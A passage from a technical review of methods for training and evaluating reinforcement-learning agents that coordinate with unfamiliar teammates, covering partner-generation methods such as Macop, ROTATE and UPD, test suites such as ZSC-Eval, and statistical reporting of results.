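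A large dissimilarity, however, doesn't imply a drop in return, as the partners with different routes to A show. Dissimilarity can be large even when two partners behave almost identically. A partner that always goes to A and one that goes to B once in a hundred games have a dissimilarity of at least 1, because only the second ever goes to B. A learner that goes to A earns 10 with the first and 9.9 with the second. Any two deterministic partners that behave differently also have a dissimilarity of at least 1, so a set that represented every dissimilar partner would be nearly as large as the full list.

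Low returns are thus useful for picking out the differences that affect the learner. But they can mislead when a partner earns nothing with anyone, such as one that never leaves the centre. That partner is new but does not call for a new response. The corollary also assumes that the learner still works well with its earlier partners. If it has forgotten how to work with one, the search may find that partner again and treat it as new.

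### How Macop generates partners and trains the learner

Some of the games in the paper have more than two agents, so Macop generates *partner groups*. A group contains all the learner's teammates, which in a two-player game means one partner. With the settings for most games, training goes as follows:

1. Macop trains four partner groups to earn high returns in self-play and to behave differently from one another.
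2. It trains the learner with each group in turn.
3. It copies the groups and trains the copies to maximise their average self-play return, plus 0.1 times the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them, minus 0.1 times their average return with the current learner.
4. It puts the four old groups and the four new ones together, removes the two with the lowest self-play returns, and then removes the two that do best with the learner.
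5. It calculates a stopping ratio for the remaining four. If the ratio is too low, it goes back to step 2 with these groups.

Training with one group of partners after another can make the learner forget the earlier ones. To prevent this, Macop gives the learner a shared network with several output *heads* that can each choose actions differently. It trains a new head for each group and keeps that head only if it does at least as well with the group as the best existing head. A penalty discourages large changes to the shared part of the network. In testing, the learner tries different heads over some episodes with an unfamiliar partner, then continues with the one that earned the most reward.

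### The stopping ratio

The rule for stopping compares the learner's worst result with the partners' own standard of play:

- stopping ratio = lowest return of the learner with any new group ÷ average self-play return of the new groups

Macop stops training if the ratio reaches 0.5. Suppose four new groups have self-play returns of 10, 10, 8 and 8, which average 9, and the learner earns 9, 8, 7 and 5 with them. The ratio is the learner's lowest return divided by that average, 5 ÷ 9, or 0.56, so training ends. If the lowest return were 4, the ratio would be 0.44 and training would continue.

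A threshold of 0.5 permits a substantial shortfall. In the corner game, a learner that has mastered only C and D earns 6 with partners at A and B, whose self-play return is 10. If the new partners all go to A or B, the ratio is 0.6 and training stops, although the learner earns 4 points less than the self-play return. A learner that has mastered only A and B would have a ratio of 0.75 with new partners at C and D. The designer would need a threshold above 0.75 to ensure that the learner trained with partners at all four corners.

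Dividing by an average can distort the result when partners differ in skill, as two examples show:

| Self-play returns of four new partners | Learner's returns with them | Stopping ratio | Lowest ratio for a single partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 4 | 10, 10, 10, 4 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 4, 4 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

In the top row, the learner does as well as possible with everyone, but training continues because one partner is weak. In the bottom row, training stops although the learner loses 7 points with its strongest partner. Dividing the learner's return with each partner by that partner's self-play return, and then taking the lowest ratio, would avoid both mistakes. But any ratio depends on where the scale of returns starts. Adding 10 points to every episode would raise 6 ÷ 10 (0.6) to 16 ÷ 20 (0.8) without changing how anyone plays.

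Yuan and colleagues tested different thresholds in a foraging game with four pieces of food and found that 0.5 worked best. They explain that a low threshold ends training before it has produced enough incompatible partners, while a high one is hard to reach and may lead the learner to overfit to particular partners. Because this result comes from one game, it doesn't establish 0.5 as a general standard.

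### A run that nearly stopped too early

Yuan and colleagues describe one run in detail. In their Predator-Prey game, two predators chase three randomly moving prey. They earn a reward only if both catch the same prey at the same time, so each choice of prey is a different convention.

Of the first four partners, three specialised in catching the first prey and one in catching the second. The learner developed one head for each of these two prey. In the second iteration, a new partner learned to catch the third prey, and the learner added another head. Training continued until the seventh iteration, when Macop had produced 28 partner groups and 10 heads.

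The stopping ratio passed the 0.5 threshold in the second iteration, and training continued only because the settings required at least four iterations in this game. The paper gives no score for the learner at that point, so it is unclear how much lower its score would have been if training had stopped there. The ratio later fell below the threshold and then passed it again, so a single reading above it is weak evidence that the search has finished. Requiring several in a row would be safer. Training also stops after ten iterations if the criterion has still not been met.

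The final numbers depend partly on how Macop adds groups and keeps heads, so they don't measure how many partners the game requires. With three prey, Macop ended with 28 groups and 10 heads partly because each iteration adds four groups, whether or not all of them are useful. It also keeps a new head after any measured improvement, however small.

### Whether a larger fixed set would do as well

Yuan and colleagues tested whether Macop does better only because it trains with more partners. They trained learners with fixed sets of 1 to 15 partners from a method they call TrajeDi, in the four-food foraging game and in a game where two agents must go to separate landmarks. Their version is simpler than the original TrajeDi because it rewards the divergence between action probabilities in each state. The learner's score rose with the number of partners and then levelled off well below Macop's.

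The partners' cross-play returns suggest a reason. In the foraging game, TrajeDi's partners did almost as well with one another as with their own teammates, so they probably required few different responses. Macop's partners did noticeably worse with one another. When returns level off, it may be because the generator keeps producing partners that call for the same responses. A designer who stops at that point has learned when this generator stops helping, which can happen long before the set covers every convention. (*PopGen* also reports a levelling-off, which a later section examines.)

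The test somewhat favoured Macop. The test set pooled the partners generated by all the methods in the comparison, so each learner was tested with some partners it had trained with. The other three methods used six partners each in the main comparison, so if the Predator-Prey test included every partner from one run of each method, 28 came from Macop and 18 from the others. Macop's learner also trained for 4.2 million steps (28 groups at 150,000 steps each), compared with 1 million for the learners in the other methods.

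The main comparison covered eight scenarios in four environments. The next table gives the average improvement over a learner that trained on Macop's partners one after another with no protection against forgetting:

| Method | Source of partners | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Macop | Macop | 60% |
| TrajeDi, simplified | Fixed set | 42% |
| LIPO | Fixed set | 36% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Fixed set | 26% |
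| Macop with a single head | Macop | 9% |
| Macop with a randomly chosen head | Macop | About 0% |

With only one head, the learner did worse with Macop's partners than other learners did with fixed sets of partners. Much of Macop's advantage therefore depends on how the learner stores its responses and tries them out on a new partner. The comparison does not show how a learner with several heads would have done with TrajeDi's partners, so it does not separate the benefit of better partners from the benefit of a better learner.

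### What a failed search leaves open

Yuan and colleagues take a ratio above the threshold as a sign that the partners now cover the policy space. That follows only if the search would have found any remaining gap. Macop's search starts from existing partners, trains for a limited number of steps, and maximises a particular score, any of which can cause it to miss a convention.

The corner game shows how the score alone can hide a gap in the set of partners. Suppose the learner has mastered A and B. Leaving aside the diversity bonus, a new partner that goes to C earns 8 in self-play and 6 with the learner, so it scores 8 − 0.1 × 6 = 7.4. A copy of the partner at A scores 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9, so the search picks the copy. The diversity bonus is too small to change this, because it is at most 0.14 for four partners, while replacing one copy of A with a partner at C lowers the average score by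 0.4. Removing the partners with the lowest self-play returns makes the partner at C even less likely to stay in the set. The search ends with partners only at A and B. The learner earns 10 with each of them, so the stopping ratio is a perfect 1.0 even though two of the four corners have no partner.

Here the learner would lose only 2 points at C, which a threshold of 0.5 allows. But suppose the payoff for going to A or B with a partner at C were 3 instead of 6. A partner at C would then score 7.7, still less than a copy of A. The true ratio would be 3 ÷ 8, or 0.38, which is below the threshold, so training would continue after a thorough search. This search would still report 1.0, and training would stop.

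Repeating the search with new random seeds helps when the search fails by chance. If each run had a 30 per cent chance of finding a missing convention, five runs would all miss it about 17 per cent of the time, and ten runs about 3 per cent. Repetition doesn't help when the score favours the wrong partners, as it does here, so the designer needs a different score or a different generator.

A designer can also test the search on a known gap by training the learner on three of the four corners, running the search repeatedly, and counting how often it finds the fourth. If it usually does, a later search that finds nothing is better evidence that no similar gap remains. That result is still poor evidence about conventions that are much harder to discover than the one withheld.

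### Searching for regret instead of low returns

Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, also keep generating partners, but look for *cooperative regret*. This is the return that a best response would earn with a partner, minus the return the learner earns, so it is the same quantity as the shortfall defined earlier, applied to the learner itself. ROTATE trains each new partner to increase the regret and trains the learner to reduce it:

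- objective = find the learner whose largest regret, over all competent partners, is as small as possible

A partner is competent if the best response to it earns at least a chosen return. Without this condition, regret can be high for partners that make cooperation needlessly difficult.

Wang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to reach zero regret, the obvious place to stop because the learner would then be a best response to every competent partner. In their example, two agents each pick one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they pick different ones. One partner always picks the first object and another always picks the second, so no learner can do as well as possible with both.

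The one-shot corner game has the same problem. A learner that chooses C or D with equal probability earns 6 with a partner at A, where the best response earns 10, and 4 with a partner at C, where the best response earns 8. Its regret is 4 in both cases, and no other mixture of corners has a lower maximum regret. Training with more partners cannot reduce this figure, so a stopping threshold below 4 would never be met, even though the partner set already contains all four corners. Regret can be much lower if the agents can watch each other move.

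To keep partners competent, ROTATE adds a reward for the return they earn with their best response. Wang and colleagues first analyse a simple form, in which a weight λ multiplies this return:

- partner's score = regret + λ × return with best response

The highest-scoring partner provably earns at least λ/(λ + 1) times the highest possible return plus 1/(λ + 1) times the lowest return any partner could have with the learner. If the highest return is 10 and the lowest is 0, a λ of 1 guarantees at least 5, and a λ of 4 guarantees at least 8. Apart from a diversity bonus and a constant multiplier, Macop's score is the same formula with a λ of 9. That guarantees a return of at least 9, which excludes any partner that always goes to C or D. In this example, a partner at C can score higher than a copy of A only if λ is below 1.

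This guarantee covers play from the start of an episode, so a partner can still behave badly in situations it reaches only with the learner. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that cooks well in a narrow corridor but shuts down for the rest of the episode if its partner comes too close. The best response to the chef is to keep away, which never triggers the shutdown. ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from states throughout the episode, including those the partner reaches with the learner.

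This change was tested in a five-step game with two cooperative actions and a third that costs a point and ends the game. When partners maximised regret from the start of the episode only, they chose the harmful action almost every time in more than a third of the 341 possible states. With ROTATE, the probability of choosing it was close to zero in all of them.

ROTATE keeps every partner it generates and trains the learner with partners drawn uniformly from this growing collection. It does not concentrate on the hardest partners because some may have regret that training cannot remove. It has no test for complete coverage and runs for a number of iterations set in advance, so deciding how many partners to include becomes a matter of deciding how much computation to use.

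One comparison trained each method for the same number of steps on Level-Based Foraging and five Overcooked kitchens, with between 9 and 13 test partners per task. ROTATE had the highest average return in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone. The best method there trained the learner against partners that minimised the team's return. In two other kitchens, CoMeDi did about as well as ROTATE.

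Making training partners more cooperative did not always produce a better learner. In Counter Circuit, intermediate rewards for competence gave the best results with new partners, while in Level-Based Foraging larger rewards were better. ROTATE also takes a lot of compute because it trains each partner and its best response from scratch, and errors in the best response can bias its estimate of regret.

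### Generating partners without keeping a set

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, do not train partners at all. Their method, UPD, makes a partner by mixing the current learner's policy with random actions:

- partner's policy = ε × random policy + (1 − ε) × learner's policy

Here ε is the share of a partner's behaviour that is random, not a tolerance. UPD picks ε at random between 0 and 1 for each partner, so the partners range from a copy of the learner to one that moves entirely at random. Some partners also have a lasting preference for certain actions, such as moving left.

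UPD generates 8,192 candidates, plays ten episodes with each, and measures the variance of the team's returns. It trains the learner with the 512 highest-variance partners for four rounds, then replaces them all. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call this variance *learnability*, because it is low when the learner always succeeds or always fails. If an episode earns either 10 or 0, the variance is 25 when half the episodes succeed, 9 when nine in ten do, and 0 when all do.

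Regret and learnability can favour different partners. The following table uses the one-shot corner game with a reward of 1 for meeting and 0 otherwise, and a learner that always goes to A:

| Partner | Learner's average return | Regret | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A 25%, C 75% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| A 50%, C 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The learner has the most to gain from practising with the partner that always goes to C, which has the highest regret but zero variance. The partner that splits its time equally between A and C has the highest variance, although the learner is already doing as well as anyone could with it. Variance measures uncertainty about the outcome, some of which comes from the partner's own random choices. High learnability therefore doesn't prove there is a gap, and low learnability doesn't rule one out.

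Choosing the partners with the lowest returns would not solve the problem. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried this in early experiments, it favoured partners that moved almost at random, and learning stalled. UPD does not require partners to be competent, so the hardest partners could be useless.

In five Overcooked kitchens, UPD earned more on average with new partners than methods with large fixed sets:

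| Method | Training partners | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| UPD | Mixtures chosen by variance | 94.4 |
| UPD without selection | Mixtures chosen at random | 90.0 |
| UPD without action preferences | Mixtures chosen by variance | 85.6 |
| E3T | Mixtures, ε fixed for each kitchen | 76.8 |
| MEP | Fixed set of 48 | 67.8 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Fixed set of 48 | 45.2 |
| Self-play | The learner itself | 40.4 |

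Most of UPD's improvement over E3T, an earlier method of mixing policies, came from varying the mixtures, because UPD kept 13.2 points of its 17.6-point advantage without selection by variance. However, Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than UPD in Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to pass items to each other (50.6 against 48.7). The test partners included random agents, agents that stood still and agents that did only part of the job. UPD's training partners resemble some of these, which may have raised its average.

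UPD agents also earned significantly higher returns with human partners than agents trained with E3T, MEP or self-play. Twelve participants played 144 games, divided equally among the four types of agent. A later version of *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, published in 2026, adds Level-Based Foraging and again reports strong results.

Mixing the learner's actions with random ones mostly varies partners' skill and simple habits, as Ruhdorfer and colleagues acknowledge. A preference for moving down and right could take a partner to C on the grid, but such a preference is unlikely to produce an elaborate convention such as a new system of hints in Hanabi. The partners are partly copies of the learner, so they also improve as it does. In Asymmetric Advantages, the lowest average return with any candidate rose from about 20 to 120 between the early and middle stages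 of training, but some of that rise may have come from better partners. Higher returns with newly generated partners are therefore not a reliable sign that it is safe to stop. UPD, like ROTATE, runs for a fixed amount of training. A designer who wants to know whether more would help has to test the learner with partners from another source.

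## Building a test with partners the agent has not met

A test with partners from another source takes six steps to build:

1. State which teammates deployment may bring: how skilled they are, what habits they have, and whether they adapt.
2. Generate candidate partners by a different route from the one that produced the training partners.
3. Select a subset in which no single convention dominates.
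4. Check how far the selected partners overlap with the training partners.
5. Have the learner play with each partner, and score the results.
6. Report how much the scores might change with other partners or another training run.

It is best to settle the first three steps before seeing any results, because otherwise it is easy to keep the partners that suit a favoured method. For *PopGen*, the researchers specified four scripted test partners per game in advance and never showed their behaviours to the language models that wrote the training partners.

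The first step should also include environments the agent has not trained in. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents in 100 new Overcooked kitchens. Agents trained in a single kitchen failed there, even those trained with deliberately varied partners. Testing them with new partners in the original kitchen would not have revealed this failure.

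### Comparing the kinds of test partner

The next table adapts a comparison by Wang and colleagues, who built the ZSC-Eval test toolkit.

| Test partners | Cost | Realism | Independence from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | High, and nobody can repeat a session exactly | Highest, if they resemble the intended users | Strong, unless the learner trained on their play |
| Imitations of people | Moderate, once records of play exist | Partial, as they may miss much of the variety | Strong, unless the learner used the same records |
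| Self-play agents | Low | Low | Weak if the training partners also came from self-play |
| Scripted specialists | High in complex games | Depends on the designer | Strong if the designer keeps them out of training |
| Reward-shaped agents | Low | Depends on the behaviours the designer rewards | Weak if the training partners came from similar rewards |

Tests with people don't need large payments. Participants in ZSC-Eval's human study received about 59 yuan for a half-hour session, and Zhang and colleagues paid 73 online participants an average of $19.46 an hour. The larger problem is that a designer can't call people back after every change to the learner. People also improve as they play, so both studies randomised the order of the agents. In the ZSC-Eval study, participants could tell the agents apart only by the colour of their hats.

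Self-play agents are easy to produce, but a new random seed may not make them new to the learner. When Wang and colleagues compared two pools of self-play agents trained with different seeds, the pools behaved alike. A test can instead pool the agents from all the methods being compared, but a learner may then be paired with some of its own training partners, as in Macop's test. Removing those partners would mean testing the methods with different sets of partners.

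The choice of test partner can also change which method looks best. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) compared a method called COLE with MEP and others, using 130 valid records from human participants. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, MEP did slightly better than COLE with people, apparently because its agent always moved counterclockwise, but its performance fell with less capable artificial partners. A predictable route may help only partners who can adapt to it, as people can.

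Testing an agent with several kinds of partner shows where its performance starts to drop. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests the learner first with partners from its own training run, then with separately trained agents, agents trained by other methods, agents that imitate people, and finally people. It also counts blocked moves per delivery, which can reveal poor coordination that the team's score does not show.

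### Imitating people and keeping the imitations hidden

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built imitations of human Hanabi players from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. They began with behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the action a person took in each situation. Clones tend to play badly in situations that the records do not contain, so the researchers trained them further in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the cloned policy:

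- training loss = (1 − λ) × reinforcement learning loss + λ × divergence from the cloned policy

If λ is too low, the agent can drift towards its own conventions, as ordinary self-play agents do, but if λ is too high, it keeps the clone's weaknesses.

The researchers checked in three ways that the finished agents still played like people. They paired the agents with the original clones, measured how well the agents predicted human moves in unseen games, and compared the agents' style of play with the human records. The style measures included how much players knew about the cards they played and how readily they gave hints.

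All the recorded games came from one website and followed one family of conventions, though players mixed and adapted them. The challenge also has only two imitation agents for each team size. A learner that does well with these agents can probably work with players from that website, but may still fail with people who learned Hanabi elsewhere.

A fixed test also becomes less independent each time a designer uses it, because the designer can keep changes that happen to raise the score. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore run the imitation agents on their own server instead of releasing them. A team must register its experiment in advance and then gets 1,000 games.

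### How ZSC-Eval generates and selects partners

ZSC-Eval assumes that a designer can describe the teammates in deployment by the events they seek or avoid. Each candidate partner gets its own reward:

- partner's reward = game reward + sum of (weight × event) over the chosen events

In Overcooked, for example, the weight for taking an onion from the dispenser can be −20, 0 or 10. A weight of −20 produces a partner that avoids fetching onions, so the learner has to fetch them. At most three events can have a non-zero weight, which excludes very odd combinations. The game reward discourages sabotage, although ZSC-Eval sometimes reduces it to a tenth of its usual size.

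The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Draw the weights at random. Train a partner on the resulting reward, alongside a teammate that receives only the game reward. The teammate becomes the partner's approximate best response.
2. Repeat this to get up to 194 candidates, and exclude any that cannot deliver a soup with their best response.
3. Select the subset whose best responses differ most, using BR-Div, the determinant score described earlier.
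4. Add a weaker version of each selected partner, saved earlier in training, when the team earned about half as much.
5. Train a best response to each partner in the final set.
6. Have the learner play 50 episodes with each of the 20 or 30 partners.

The third step is necessary because random weights may produce many partners with the same convention, and those partners would dominate the average. But a balanced subset does not show how often each kind of partner will occur in deployment. Suppose a learner scores 1.0 with one kind of partner and 0.2 with another. Its average is 0.6 if both count equally, but 0.92 if nine in ten real teammates are of the first kind. A designer who knows these frequencies should report both averages.

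The weaker versions add variety in skill. Wang and colleagues split the test partners at the median self-play return. With the stronger half, the learners fell further short of the best response and benefited less from a larger training population.

ZSC-Eval is less independent of hidden-utility self-play (HSP) than of other methods it tests, because HSP also trains its learner with partners that have event-based rewards. HSP ranked first in 13 of 27 comparisons in Overcooked, more than any other method. Part of that lead may come from training with similar partners, although HSP also came first with people in one of the two kitchens in the human study.

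The result also depends on which events the designer lists. If none of them concerns where a partner puts things down, the rewards will not be designed to produce partners that differ in that habit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that designing the events takes care and that a list is unlikely to cover everything.

### Checking for overlap with the training partners

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to adapt to a partner using records of the pair's recent episodes. The training partners came from HSP and MEP, and the test partners from ZSC-Eval's procedure. Because HSP and ZSC-Eval use similar rewards, the researchers checked for overlap between the two sets of partners in two ways, both in the Coordination Ring kitchen.

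One check swapped partners and responses between the training and test sets, and only the original pairs earned high returns. An agent that had only memorised one of the training responses would therefore have done badly with the test partners.

Low returns in the main check, as in any cross-play table, may mean that the responses are fragile rather than that the partners need different ones. A designer can check for this by retraining a partner with the same reward and a new random seed, then pairing the retrained partner with the response to the original. If the return falls here too, fragility may explain the low returns in the main check.

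In the other check, the researchers compared the partners' action probabilities in 10,000 random states. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.3314 between training and test partners, and 0.2976 between a random policy and the test partners. The researchers conclude that the training partners resembled the test partners less than a random policy did.

This shows that the two groups act differently on average, but a random policy is a weak baseline. It gives every action some probability, so it always partly overlaps with a purposeful partner. On the five-by-five grid, two partners that start towards corner A by different routes call for the same response, yet their divergence from each other at the starting position is 0.69. Each has a divergence of only 0.42 from a random mover.

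An average over all pairs can also hide test partners that are exact copies of training partners. The *CooT* experiment had 36 training partners and ten test partners in this kitchen, or 360 pairs. If every test partner were a copy of a different training partner, only ten pairs would have zero divergence. The average would still be 0.3314 if the other 350 averaged 0.341.

Finding the closest training partner to each test partner is more informative. Zhang and colleagues used a similar measure to look for near-duplicates within partner sets. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, MEP's eight partners had an overall divergence of 0.200, but the divergence between the closest two was only 0.005. A designer can use the same measure to compare training partners with test partners. The divergence between two copies of a partner trained with different seeds shows roughly what counts as close.

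For each test partner, the designer should also divide the highest return that any training response earns with that partner by the return of the partner's own best response. A result near 1 means that training already included a suitable response. Such a partner can stay in the test, since the agent may also meet familiar teammates in deployment, but the designer should report its score separately from those of less familiar partners.

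### Dividing by the best response's return

Some partners limit what any teammate can achieve. In the *CooT* experiments in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the best responses to nine of the ten test partners earned between 80 and 220. Stronger partners have more influence on the mean return, because an agent can gain or lose more reward with them.

ZSC-Eval corrects for this with a measure called best-response proximity, or BR-Prox. For one partner, it is:

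- BR-Prox = the learner's return ÷ the best response's return

The next table shows two imaginary learners with two partners, whose best responses earn 220 and 80. BR-Prox is in brackets.

| Learner | With the partner whose best response earns 220 | With the partner whose best response earns 80 | Mean return | Mean BR-Prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 198 (0.90) | 24 (0.30) | 111 | 0.60 |
| Y | 132 (0.60) | 72 (0.90) | 102 | 0.75 |

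X has the higher mean return because it does well with the strong partner, while Y has the higher BR-Prox because it gets most of what is possible with the weak partner. X is the better choice if the only goal is more soup. A designer who wants every teammate to get nearly the best possible help may prefer Y, though Y loses 88 points with the strong partner. Averaging the shortfalls would also favour X, since it gives the same ranking as mean return.

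The two measures often agree. Across the five kitchens in *CooT*, they rank eight methods in the same order, apart from one tie in BR-Prox.

BR-Prox is less reliable when the best response earns very little. A soup is worth 20 points in most of these kitchens, so one soup more or less per episode changes BR-Prox by 0.5 if the best response earns 40, but by only 0.09 if it earns 220. When the best response earns nothing, the ratio is undefined. *CooT* excludes such partners, and three of its five kitchens had one. Excluding them is reasonable if nobody can succeed with them, but training may have failed to find a good response. If training finds a response that is not the best, BR-Prox will be too high and can exceed 1.

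Scores can also depend on which role the learner plays. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) pairs its agent with 12 reward-shaped partners and plays five episodes in each of the two roles, or 120 episodes in total. An agent tested in only one role could score well without having learned the other.

### Comparing the rankings with human results

A cheap test is most useful if it ranks learners in the same order as people would. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check this directly.

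Wang and colleagues did so in two Overcooked kitchens, with usable data from 145 people. They ranked HSP, MEP, Fictitious Co-Play, COLE and self-play by their results with people, then by their results with three kinds of artificial partner. To compare the rankings, they used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order, around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. For five methods without ties, it is:

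- correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank ÷ 20)

In Coordination Ring, for example, Fictitious Co-Play ranked second and HSP third in the results with people, while ZSC-Eval ranked them the other way round. Two methods differ by one place each, so the correlation is 1 − 2 ÷ 20, or 0.90. The last column of the table gives the correlation without self-play, which came last in every ranking.

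| Kitchen | Test partners | Correlation with human results | Without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coordination Ring | Imitations of people | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Coordination Ring | Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Counter Circuit | ZSC-Eval | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | Imitations of people | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Counter Circuit | Self-play agents | 0.10 | −0.80 |

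ZSC-Eval matched the human ranking at least as well as the other tests in both kitchens. Testing with imitations of people matched it equally well in Coordination Ring, so ZSC-Eval's advantage over that test comes only from Counter Circuit. Testing with self-play agents matched the human ranking least well. Among the four stronger methods in Counter Circuit, it ranked the method that did best with people last and the one that did worst with people first.

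Five methods are too few for a precise estimate of the correlation. There are 120 ways to order them, and a random order would have a correlation of at least 0.90 about 4 per cent of the time and at least 0.60 about 18 per cent of the time. Ranks also ignore the size of the differences, so two methods with almost equal scores can swap ranks by chance. All the participants were between 18 and 35 and came through a university platform, so other people might have produced a different order.

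### Reporting more than the mean

The next table shows how much an average can leave out. It gives average rewards in Overcooked from *PopGen* for learners trained with its partners and for learners trained with CoMeDi.

| Test partner | Learners trained with PopGen | Learners trained with CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|
| Only fills the pot | 36 | 11 |
| Fetches dishes and serves | 53 | 141 |
| Fills and starts the pot | 341 | 81 |
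| Waits for soup and serves | 53 | 112 |
| Mean | 121 | 86 |

PopGen's learners have the higher mean, mostly because of one partner, but CoMeDi's learners earn more than twice as much as PopGen's with both partners that serve the soup. A designer who expects teammates of that kind should choose CoMeDi despite its lower mean.

The *worst-case* score is the learner's return with its hardest test partner. Finding this score for each training run before averaging is best, because different runs may fail with different partners. *PopGen* reports that self-play learners in a game with four meeting points and a reward of 2 for meeting averaged 0.40 with the partner that was hardest overall. But in every run, the learner earned nothing with at least one partner.

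Worst-case scores tend to fall as a test includes more partners, so they are comparable only between learners tested with the same set. They also tend to be too low because of chance. If a learner were equally good with 20 partners, its lowest average would still typically be nearly two standard errors below the true value. The designer can correct for this by having the learner play new episodes with the partner that had the lowest score.

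A *lower quantile* depends less on any single partner than the worst score does. The 10th percentile, for instance, is the score that the learner reaches or exceeds with about 90 per cent of partners. With ten partners, this is hardly different from the worst score, so lower quantiles are useful only for larger tests. With 20 partners, one could also report the average of the lowest four scores.

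ZSC-Eval's standard summary of BR-Prox is the average of the middle half of the scores, which is stable but leaves out the worst partners. A learner that scores 1 with 15 partners and 0 with the other five would get a 1. Wang and colleagues recommend also reporting the range of the middle half, but that would not reveal the failures in this example either. A designer who cares about failures needs to report the lower scores or the result with each partner.

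### Allowing for the choice of partners

Scores can change with the choice of test partners, even if they all come from the same pool. *CooT* repeated its test in Coordination Ring with two more sets of partners drawn at random. Average returns were as follows:

| Learner | Set chosen by BR-Div | Random set 1 | Random set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 |
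| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| Behavioural cloning | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 |

Only behavioural cloning kept the same rank, although the paper describes the relative results as stable. CooT ranked third, second and first. Each score is an average over three training runs, and some of the runs varied a lot, so this test does not show which of the top three methods is best.

Running more episodes with the same partners reduces the error in each partner's score, but doesn't show how well the agent works with anyone else. The margin of error should therefore reflect the number of partners. One way to estimate it is to resample the test partners with replacement many times and see how much the average score varies. A designer comparing training methods, and not just trained agents, should also repeat the training with several random seeds.

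Likewise, if 50 people play ten games each, the study has 50 independent participants, not 500. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* plans a study in which 100 people will play alone and with four types of agent. Its analysis gives each participant a separate baseline, so a skilled player does not make one agent look better than another.

### What a run of successes can prove

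Suppose a designer draws 15 partners at random from the deployment population, and the learner succeeds with all of them. The designer has defined success in advance, for example as a BR-Prox of at least 0.5. If the learner fails with a share p of the whole population, the chance of 15 successes in a row is:

- (1 − p)^15

The chance of 15 successes is 5 per cent when the failure rate p is about 0.18. Higher failure rates would make 15 successes less likely, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 18 per cent. Even after a perfect result, the learner could still fail with more than one teammate in six.

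| Partners tested, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one failure among 15 partners, the bound rises to about 28 per cent. Playing 50 episodes with each partner does not lower the bound. A designer who counted 750 separate successes would get a bound of 0.4 per cent, which would be wrong because the episodes involve only 15 partners.

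The same calculation works for the lowest score in the sample. If 15 partners chosen at random all earn at least 60 points with the learner, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that at least 82 per cent of the population would too.

These bounds do not hold for hand-picked partners, because scripted specialists and partners selected by BR-Div are not a random sample of the teammates in deployment and may be harder or easier to work with. If partners are drawn at random from a generator, the bound is valid only for partners from that generator. To get a bound for human users, the designer has to test the learner with a random sample of them.

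## Telling a gap in the partner set from a failure of the learner

A learner that does badly with a new partner may never have learned a suitable response, or it may have learned one and failed to use it. Training with more varied partners can help it learn a missing response, but may do little if it fails to use the responses it already has. A designer should therefore find out which problem caused a low score before generating more partners.

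### Splitting the shortfall in two

The shortfall with a new partner σ is the best possible return minus the learner's return. Suppose the designer has trained a separate response to each training partner, as for a cross-play table, and has stored them all. The best return that any stored response earns with σ divides the shortfall into two parts:

- coverage gap = best possible return with σ − best stored response's return with σ
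- learner gap = best stored response's return with σ − learner's return with σ

Adding the two parts cancels the stored response's return and leaves the shortfall. The split follows from the definitions, but it is not a published metric, so neither part has an established threshold.

A learner has trained on the grid, under the corner payoffs, with one partner that goes to A and one that goes to B. The stored responses are going to A and going to B. The learner then meets a partner that goes to C. The best possible return with this partner is 8, and either stored response earns 6. If the learner reaches A or B in five episodes out of six and gets stuck in the sixth, it earns 5 on average. The coverage gap is 8 − 6 = 2, and the learner gap is 6 − 5 = 1.

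The next table compares this case with two others in which the new partner also goes to C.

| Training partners | Best possible | Best stored response | Learner | Coverage gap | Learner gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| A, B | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 | −2 |

The learner in the middle row picks a corner at random and earns 5, the same as the learner in the top row. But its partner set already includes C, so the whole shortfall is a learner gap.

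The coverage gap is never negative, because the stored responses are themselves possible policies. The learner gap can be negative if the learner does something that no stored response does. In the bottom row, the learner trained in the one-shot game, where it could not tell its two partners apart, so it learned to go to C, which earns 6 with either. Going to C also happens to be the best response to the new partner. The shortfall can therefore be zero even when the partner set has a gap. With a partner at D, this learner would earn 0, while both stored responses would earn 6.

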